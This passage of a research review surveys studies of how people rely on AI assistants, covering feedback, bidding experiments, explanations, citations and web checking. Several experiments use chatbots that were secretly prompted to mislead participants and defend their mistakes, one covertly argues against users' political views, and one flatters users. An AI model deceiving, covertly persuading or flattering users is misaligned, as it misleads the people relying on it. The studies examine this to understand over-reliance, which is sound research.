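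The human advisers were other participants, not experts. The researchers randomly assigned them an answer to defend, and about half the time it was one they had rejected. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made a false statement (for example, that helium makes a balloon defy gravity) in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the AI.

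This may explain why a good record helped the AI so much more than it helped the human advisers. People noticed that the always-right human advisers made fewer mistakes than the half-right ones, but followed their advice only slightly more often, perhaps because a bad explanation can make people doubt a right answer.

The comparison also gives little evidence of how people react to the label "AI", because Jones and colleagues called every adviser "an advisor". Among people who talked to the AI, 94 percent recognised it. Those who talked to a human guessed no better than chance, and their guess made no clear difference to whether they switched. Jones and colleagues compared what GPT-5 and untrained people wrote when told to win an argument. A doctor or an engineer defending an answer they believed might do much better.

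### Paying for the chance to use AI

Jones and colleagues' participants lost nothing by following bad advice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave participants something to lose by relying on AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The researchers made one, three or five attempts fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed and then saw the result. At the end, they saw a summary of the tool's performance.

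Participants then had the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, writing their own prompts. They earned 50 cents for each successful diagram. For each diagram, they named the most they would pay to try, and a computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price rather than the bid and used the tool. Otherwise they paid nothing and didn't use it.

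This scheme, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, rewards honest bids. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60 percent chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 30 cents on average. If she bids 40 cents and the price is 35, she pays 5 cents more than the attempt is worth to her. If she bids 20 and the price is 25, she misses an attempt worth more than its price. As long as she doesn't much mind the risk, her best bid is 30 cents, so researchers can infer from her bid what she expects from the tool.

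People bid less when the demonstration contained more errors, but the effect was weak. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error in ten examples to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have doubted their own prompts, which would lower every bid. But even if they expected those prompts to work only 60 percent of the time with a perfect tool, they should have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents, which is twice the actual drop. The weak response may still be reasonable, since ten examples are limited evidence and people also had expectations from other AI tools.

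Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to deter people more than errors on complex ones, because people are surprised when a tool that handles hard tasks fails at easy ones. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers point out that both patterns were easy to spot, since the demonstration ran roughly from simplest to most complex or the reverse. Perhaps people don't mind odd failures if they can predict them, which a study with errors scattered at random would test.

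### Where ratings and behaviour part

Participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them did seem to fall further after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on harder ones in the diagram experiment, although the evidence is weak. A researcher who collected only ratings might have concluded that errors on simple diagrams reduce reliance, which the bids don't support.

Jones and colleagues found larger gaps between what people said about an assistant and whether they followed it. In the first experiment, 61 percent of the people who had seen the assistant fail four times still followed it on the final question. Yet when asked in the final survey how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they answered 2.5 out of 7 on average. In the second experiment, people without feedback correctly reported that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the always-wrong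 one, but they followed both about equally often.

These people may have been consistent. A rating sums up the adviser, while a decision on one question also depends on how good the person's own answer is. In the first experiment, people were close to guessing on the final question, so even a poor adviser might seem worth following. Participants also gave their ratings afterwards, once they'd had time to think back over all five conversations.

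Other studies also found a gap between what people say about AI and how much they rely on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed the evidence for claims in an AI's answers about research papers. They said they trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but their measured reliance did not clearly change. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as prone to hallucinations and shallow reasoning, but still relied on it heavily. Changing what people say about an assistant may therefore do little to change how they use it.

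Participants also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. The always-wrong assistant had been secretly prompted to mislead them, but after seeing it fail repeatedly, they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

### Learning from repeated feedback

Feedback doesn't always change how reliable people say an AI is. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI on 30 tasks involving grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of cases, the estimate didn't change.

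On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as a standard statistical rule for learning from evidence would recommend. Biswas and colleagues found that this average combined many estimates that didn't change with some that moved by close to the recommended amount. They caution that people who reported the same number may still have changed their minds, because they may have rounded their answers or not bothered to report a small shift.

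With feedback over repeated trials, people can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence and predicted whether its answer was right. Their predictions improved with immediate feedback, even when the researchers made high confidence a sign of lower accuracy.

### What longer studies would need

Five short conversations in one sitting are a poor model of months with an assistant. Jones and colleagues' no-feedback results also come only from students at one American university, because everyone in the fourth experiment, which had a broader group of adults, received feedback. Their assistant was also instructed to defend its answer and build rapport. An ordinary assistant might admit a mistake when a user objects, which would help the user learn that it makes mistakes, but it might also present its errors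 exactly like its correct answers, which would make learning harder.

Real products also differ much less in reliability than an assistant that is always right and one that is always wrong. Suppose one assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time and another 4 percent, and an office worker asks ten questions every working day. After eight weeks she will have 400 answers, with about 8 errors if she used the first assistant or 16 if she used the second. If she notices 40 percent of them, she will remember about three errors or six. She could hardly judge an assistant's reliability from so few errors, and an update might change it in the meantime.

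A longer study would have to randomly assign people to assistants with different error rates and follow them for months. It would need reliable reference answers for a sample of their questions, including those where nobody noticed a problem, and a record of what people did with the assistant's answers. It should also vary the timing and reliability of feedback, not only whether people receive it, because feedback at work often arrives late or comes from a colleague who may be wrong.

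Chat logs alone can't show whether trust follows an assistant's track record. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but not most of their beliefs or later decisions. Users' own reports can also be inaccurate. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified everything an AI gave them, yet they accepted its summaries uncritically.

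Long experiments with chatbots are feasible, and their results can differ greatly from those of a single session. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income for eight weeks and barely changed them, while one openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect. People may hold political opinions more firmly than they hold answers to everyday questions. The study also compared covert with open persuasion, so it can't show that the effect of factual errors would shrink over time. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment on an assistant's error rate.

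## Explanations, answer length and citations

People who get no feedback on an assistant's accuracy have to judge its answers from what is on the screen. An assistant can give the same answer in five words or five paragraphs, with or without links, and in a confident or hesitant tone. An explanation may contain evidence that helps a reader spot a mistake, or it may only make the mistake more convincing.

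### Separating evidence from fluency

Researchers separate these effects by showing people both right and wrong answers, each in two forms that differ only in presentation. If changing the presentation increases acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it makes answers more persuasive whether or not they are right. If it mainly increases acceptance of right answers, it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

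Suppose an assistant answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets half wrong. One group of people sees only the answers, and another also sees explanations. The table gives two invented results for the second group.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Explanations that persuade generally | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
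| Explanations that improve discrimination | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.1 |

Both kinds of explanation would show the same 10-point gain if a researcher tested only right answers. Testing wrong answers as well shows that one kind left people no more accurate than before.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a case of general persuasion. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most screenshots signalled high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants who saw a signal rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. The signal therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did,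 and its effect did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers.

Both effects are small, and rating one screenshot is not the same as deciding to use the answer. Participants may also have disagreed about what the signal meant. When Warren and colleagues interviewed people beforehand, some took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer for her.

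*Trust Me on This* (2026) describes a related design, in which people compared two answers to the same query, one of them objectively better. They did not always trust the better answer more.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured decisions as well as ratings. Their 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw an answer to each question from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time.

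The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, which let them show the same answer with or without a paragraph of explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the average rates of agreement.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
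|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one. That choice lowered the d′ values, so the useful comparison is between the rows.

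Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5, so their effect was mostly to make people agree more whether or not the answer was right. When Theta was wrong, explanations also raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7 and made them less curious. Among participants who saw a wrong answer, 65 percent of those given neither an explanation nor sources wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28 percent of those given an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas sources make checking easier.

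Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. This was despite 189 of the 308 participants never opening a source. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have already been more careful. Even the people who opened a source were usually wrong, perhaps because they struggled to find the relevant fact on a long web page.

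Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One supported the answer "yes" to the question about Brazil but put the country's population at 213 million, about half of the continent's 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may also have differed in other ways. But several participants gave the Brazilian figures as their reason for disagreeing.

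### What readers infer from length and tone

The probability a language model assigns to its answer is a fairly good guide to whether that answer is right, but readers normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well readers could infer the model's internal confidence from that text.

Across the two main experiments, 301 participants each judged a model's answers to 40 questions, estimating the chance that each answer was right. Some judged answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged answers that a version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

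The researchers compared the readers with the models in two ways. They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (share of all answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

If readers give a group of answers a 90 percent chance of being right and 60 percent of them are right, the gap for that group is 30 points. When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they had a much larger calibration error than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mainly overestimated the models.

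The other measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Readers of the explanations therefore missed most of what the models' internal probabilities showed about their mistakes.

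The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Readers used to easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on whether readers rated right answers above wrong ones.

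In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in a confident, moderately confident or unsure tone, and in three lengths. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were a single sentence that gave no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at spotting mistakes. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the evidence favours no real difference. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they may have been unable to check the extra reasons. Specialists might benefit more from long explanations, although participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers.

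Tone also had a strong effect. Readers gave confident answers the highest estimates and unsure ones the lowest. But asking a model to sound unsure could also change the reasons it gave. In one example, the question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but the unsure version added a false reason for doubt, that the carts might be moving in different directions. A reader who distrusted this answer might have been responding to the physics error as well as the tone.

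The researchers then simulated an assistant whose tone matched its internal confidence. They selected the existing responses in which the two already matched, such as an unsure explanation for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. With these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. No participant spent time with an assistant whose tone was consistently informative, and someone who did might learn to use the tone even better.

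Matching did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know a better one. Across those experiments, when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer would be more useful to someone who could look up the correct one.

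### Citations that support nothing

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also raise trust among readers who don't check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Participants saw replies with zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got links from a web search for the reply, while others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions, so a reply about the moon might cite a page about tax.

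Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Random citations therefore added only about 0.13 points compared with none, and a rough calculation suggests that difference could be due to chance. The analysis also treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes every estimate look more precise than it is. Ding and colleagues' claim that even random citations increase trust is therefore less well supported than their finding that citations in general do.

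The study also provides less evidence about people who opened citations than its summary suggests. The researchers counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its number, which revealed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 replies with citations, or about 10 percent. A reader can sometimes tell from the address that a page is unrelated, but not whether a relevant page supports the reply.

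People gave lower trust ratings to replies whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as people checking because they already had doubts, but checking may instead have reduced their trust. After checking random citations, people gave an average rating of 7.55, not clearly different from the 7.73 for replies without citations. Discovering an irrelevant link also did not clearly lower their trust in the next few replies. Similarly, Jones and colleagues' participants could reject one false argument without becoming warier of the assistant.

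Participants asked their own questions, so the researchers did not control which replies were right. The experiment can show whether citations raised trust, but not whether they helped anyone catch an error.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, controlled the text more tightly by showing a representative sample of 4,927 American adults fixed AI search results on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccine schedules. Adding links raised people's trust and their willingness to share the result about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. This is stronger evidence than the smaller study's result with random links. But several topics were policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the researchers did not vary whether the answers were correct.

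These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources help. Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who read them had a chance of finding the truth. A broken link can make an answer seem more credible, but readers can't use it to find errors.

Smaller studies suggest that citations reassure many readers. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser, found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy to participants who felt no need to check them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12 percent of the time and hovered over them about 22 percent of the time, the highest rates of any system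 in the study. Satisfaction remained high even for systems with less accurate references.

### Source passages and model-written explanations

A tool could put the relevant evidence next to the answer so that people don't have to open links. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information in an experiment with 162 Americans recruited online. Participants checked 15 details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals.

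On average, 30 percent of the details were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model for plausible mistakes and edited them to match the format and precision of the right answers. For example, the location given for an article about research in Scotland might be "Alberta, Canada."

One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method picked as the closest match to the words of the AI's answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The catch and false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

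| | Full article | Three passages | Model-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Catch rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

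The calculation works because the answers people accept are the right ones they recognise and the wrong ones they miss. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes the right ones, which leaves:

catch rate = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ (2 × share of wrong answers)

For the group with explanations, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 40 percent.

Overall accuracy and confidence did not clearly differ between the groups, so neither measure would have shown that the group with explanations let more errors through. Irons and colleagues conclude that explanations encouraged inappropriate reliance and that passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

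In signal detection terms, the groups differed mainly in how readily they rejected answers. Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. The criterion, which is higher when people are less ready to reject, was about 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2 respectively. Explanations made people much more willing to accept an answer but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong, although that group's d′ is imprecise because its false-alarm rate was only 2 percent. If each group's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same and fewer than about 18 percent of answers were wrong, the group with explanations would be the most accurate of the three, but it would still miss most of the errors.

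The comparison also put model-written explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to mistake a favourable explanation for an independent check. Sometimes the model instead explained why an answer was wrong, so some of the 40 percent may have been errors that the model pointed out. An explanation that gave the case for and against each answer might have had quite a different effect.

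For simple details such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than those with an explanation. Three paragraphs may lack some of the evidence for a summary, and people given only these paragraphs tended to reject too many of these answers. The researchers excluded participants who rarely opened the supporting information, so the results describe people who at least looked at it.

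### When fluency is a reasonable cue

Trusting a fluent answer more can be sensible. Suppose a person has found that an assistant's detailed, confident answers are right 95 percent of the time and its brief, hesitant ones 70 percent. If researchers then assign detail and confidence at random, those features no longer predict accuracy, but participants who don't know this can reasonably keep relying on them.

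Persuading people to accept an assistant's answers, right or wrong, can make them more accurate if the assistant is usually right. Theta was right half the time, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is far worse than current models. Participants answered about 45 percent of questions correctly when Theta gave only an answer, 48 percent when it added an explanation and 53 percent when it added sources. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time, and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers as often as they did in the study, they would have scored 63, 72 and 69 percent, respectively. Explanations would then have helped more than sources, because they persuaded people to accept more of the right answers.

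This defence depends on whether fluency accompanies accuracy in ordinary use. Researchers could test this by collecting real answers, checking them against a trusted reference and measuring how well length and tone predict which are right. They could then compare that with how much readers rely on each cue. The low AUC with ordinary explanations suggests that readers found few useful cues in them, but it can't show whether the cues were missing or readers overlooked them.

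Another experiment could randomly assign people to one of two assistants with the same error rate. One would sound confident mainly when it was right, and the other would sound equally confident in every answer. After enough feedback, people who treat tone as evidence should rely on it with the first assistant and ignore it with the second. Participants in *Learning to Trust* made a similar adjustment with numerical confidence, but a percentage is easier to track than a tone of voice.

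This defence is harder to apply to the contradictory explanation about Brazil. Even if fluent answers are usually right, a reader who notices that 213 million is about half of 430 million has decisive evidence against this one. Readers who accepted it may not have read that far, and Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 regardless of their answers, so skimming didn't reduce their pay. A study that paid for accuracy and assigned contradictions at random would show how many people still miss a contradiction when they have a reason to look for one.

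## Whether people check when web search is available

Anyone who doubts a chatbot's answer can usually search the web. If people did this whenever an answer was wrong, fluent mistakes and decorative citations would matter much less. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how far web search protects people from chatbot errors by giving them both tools side by side and logging every page they opened.

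The researchers recruited 231 people online and analysed the results of 199, whose average age was 46. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly, and the researchers chose at random which ones it got wrong.

For each question, everyone who was shown a wrong answer saw the same one, a mistake that was common in search results. For example, one question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed the test later but became more famous for it.

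Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened Google's results, or use any other source. They had agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the address of each page they visited. The researchers measured reliance by how much participants' accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right, how often they chose its answer, and whether they looked elsewhere first.

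### Who looked elsewhere

On each question, a little over 60 percent of participants opened at least one other page. Not counting pages from other AI tools, most participants opened a page on either all six questions (82 people) or none (63). The other 54 checked only some of the answers.

People opened other pages about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, so checking seems to have been mostly a habit rather than a reaction to something odd in the answer. They were somewhat more likely to open an ordinary web page when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Only about 1 percent of the ordinary pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links.

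These figures probably overstate how often people check at home. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes, as well as some who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and opened nothing. Excluding them is a reasonable way to remove careless survey-takers, but it also removes some of the people least likely to check.

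### Whether checking rescued wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues do not report how often searching turned a wrong answer into a right one. They didn't ask participants for their own answers before showing them the chatbot's, so someone who searched and then answered correctly may have already known the answer.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more pages were not clearly more accurate. By a rough calculation, opening two or three more ordinary pages was associated with 8 percent higher odds of a right answer, but the uncertainty ranges from 18 percent lower to 42 percent higher, so the data don't rule out a modest benefit.

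The choice of questions also made searching less useful. The researchers wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and chatbots tended to fail where sources conflict. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela, the chatbot's answer, above Colombia. A participant who checked that list would have become more confident in the mistake. Searching would probably help more with a question like when a shop opens, which the shop's website can settle.

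The statistical analysis may also have hidden some of the benefit. It adjusted for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, which they rated after answering. Someone who searched and discovered that the chatbot was wrong would probably rate the question as hard for it. The adjustment in effect compares people who gave similar ratings, which removes part of the benefit of searching.

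Even so, participants depended heavily on the chatbot. After the same kind of adjustment, their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, so Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI. But individuals did no better on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of question.

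### A friendlier chatbot

Half the participants, chosen at random, got a warm version of the chatbot. It gave the same facts but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people particularly when the chatbot misleads them. However, the odds were also about 1.9 times as high when the chatbot was right, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Warmth may have made people a little more likely to agree whether or not the answer was right. The effect of warmth on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was also unclear.

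### When the source is certain to have the answer

The sources in the search experiment could be misleading. By contrast, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people could answer reliably by watching a particular part of a video. Its 917 participants answered nine questions about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible, in three rounds of three. Some had videos of under a minute and others had videos of one to five minutes.

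The researchers randomly assigned participants to have either the videos alone or the videos and an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave false answers in the third, when it was right less than about 10 percent of the time. The table shows how much less accurate participants with this assistant were in the third round than participants without any AI.

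| | Short videos | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the part with the answer | 9.4 points lower | 5.1 points lower |
| Did not watch it | 29.1 points lower | 32.5 points lower |

Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and hardly differed between people with and without AI. It was only modestly lower among people who hadn't watched the relevant part, even though those who had the false assistant were right only about 20 percent of the time.

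The researchers assigned the AI at random, but participants chose whether to watch, so we can't conclude from the table that watching prevents most of the damage. Careful people may have been more likely both to watch and to reject a false answer, and some may have watched because they already doubted the AI.

The AI also changed who watched the videos. In the third round with long videos, people without AI watched the relevant part for about 70 percent of questions, compared with about 36 percent for people with the false assistant. The non-watchers with AI therefore included many people who would have watched without it, so they are a different kind of group from the non-watchers who had no AI.

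Comparing everyone who had the false assistant with everyone who had no AI avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random. By a rough calculation, accuracy on long videos was about 75 percent without AI and about 40 percent with the false assistant. This drop is at least as large as the one among non-watchers alone, because the assistant both gave false answers and made people less likely to watch the videos.

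False answers prompted some extra checking. With short videos, participants asked the AI and then watched the relevant part for 15.7 percent of third-round questions when the assistant was giving false answers, and 7.9 percent when it was still helpful. With long videos, the figures were 13.8 and 9.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But on about half the long-video questions, people whose assistant gave false answers asked only the AI.

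The two helpful rounds probably contributed to this, as the early run of correct suggestions may have in the mammogram experiment. People whose assistant stayed helpful answered 37 percent of long-video questions by asking only the AI in the first round, and 59 percent in the third. Møller and colleagues caution that their results apply to an assistant that begins making mistakes after being helpful at first.

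To measure what checking achieves, researchers would have to assign some people to check, or at least make checking easier for some than for others, for instance by giving half the participants a link that starts the video at the right moment. *Chat but Verify* partly did this by comparing people who had to use a verification feature with people who could choose to use it. Its 477 participants used a chatbot that spread misinformation, and the paper reports that using the feature made the information seem less credible. The study had no true answers for comparison, so this result doesn't show whether checking made people better at telling true answers from false ones or only more doubtful.

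### Copying, returning and asking again

If careless use leaves recognisable traces, software could warn people while they work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people recruited at two universities. Participants ranked objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

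The researchers planted errors in each task. The chatbot ranked the survival items incorrectly, altered 11 facts from the article and gave 20 false travel details, such as wrong admission prices. It also defended its errors when participants questioned them. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the participant's final work. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

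On the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. People who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times in a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. On the article task, people who scrolled steadily through the material at the start tended to keep fewer errors.

People who returned often to the chatbot's answer tended to rely on it more. On the ranking task, the most reliant people looked back at the answer before each choice, as someone might when copying a list. Less reliant people read the answer and then placed several items by themselves. A researcher who treated every return as careful rereading would have mistaken the most reliant people for the most careful.

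Nine people with high over-reliance paused for a long time on the ranking task and then typed questions to the chatbot. One such question was "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a good reason to doubt that matches would be useful there. Asking a follow-up question can expose a weak argument, but they were asking the same chatbot that had made the mistake, so its answers weren't an independent check. One participant reported that it "convinced me". Similarly, in the search experiment, people who reported more trust in chatbots were more likely to send the chatbot a message and less likely to open another source.

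People who copy more keep more errors partly because of how errors are counted. Someone who pastes four paragraphs of travel advice will keep more planted errors than someone who writes two sentences, even if neither notices anything wrong. Heavy copying is therefore weak evidence about how carefully a person read, though it might still be a useful trigger for a warning, since their text is likely to contain more mistakes.

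Most of the patterns also come from small groups, the largest with about 36 people, and each appeared in only one or two of the tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they have too little data to predict who is over-relying. People had only 15 minutes per task, so some of the hurried copying may be due to the time limit.

### General and specific warnings

The warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments had mixed effects on people sorting tissue samples. Other studies suggest that telling people about AI's limits often changes their opinions more than their behaviour.

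In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), some final-year high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. They then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text didn't reduce this.

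*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A general warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not clearly reduce a misleading article's influence on their reasoning. A correction that identified the article's false information did reduce that influence.

General warnings may be more effective against persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested them before a chatbot tried to change people's beliefs. But that experiment measured attitudes, and people can resist an argument without checking its facts.

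Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes how researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students warned about summaries were more likely to check ChatGPT's output on the summary task. The warning had no clear effect on the maths task, where few students checked.

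Some students told the researchers that they already trusted AI to do math, and some said the time limit had reduced how much they checked. Co-author Chi B. Vu told Scientific American that competing pressures and trust in AI on certain tasks effectively "overrode" the message. Checking a hard calculation may also take more work than comparing a summary with its source. The article gives no checking rates, so it is unclear how large the improvement on summaries was or whether the two tasks really differed.

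Students who ignored the maths warning may also have been right to do so. If ChatGPT solved nearly all the problems correctly, checking every one would have taken time and brought little benefit.

### Whether trust and checking are opposites

People often check the work of someone they trust. An accountant may add up a reliable colleague's figures again because her firm requires it, or because a mistake would be expensive. She may also leave a figure she distrusts unchecked because nothing depends on it.

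In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and daily chatbot users, to test how trust in a chatbot relates to checking its answers. About 37 percent agreed with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", and about 67 percent agreed with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it".

The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (uncertainty range −0.15 to 0.17), which is close to 0, the value for no straight-line relation. Pyae argues that checking is often a routine, like proofreading. For example, one participant usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data but always checked its response.

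The survey is weaker evidence against an inverse relation between trust and checking than the correlation suggests, because five participants gave the same rating to every item. Someone who marks "agree" throughout appears to both trust and check, which can hide a negative relation among everyone else. Without those five people, the correlation was −0.12, with a range from −0.28 to 0.04.

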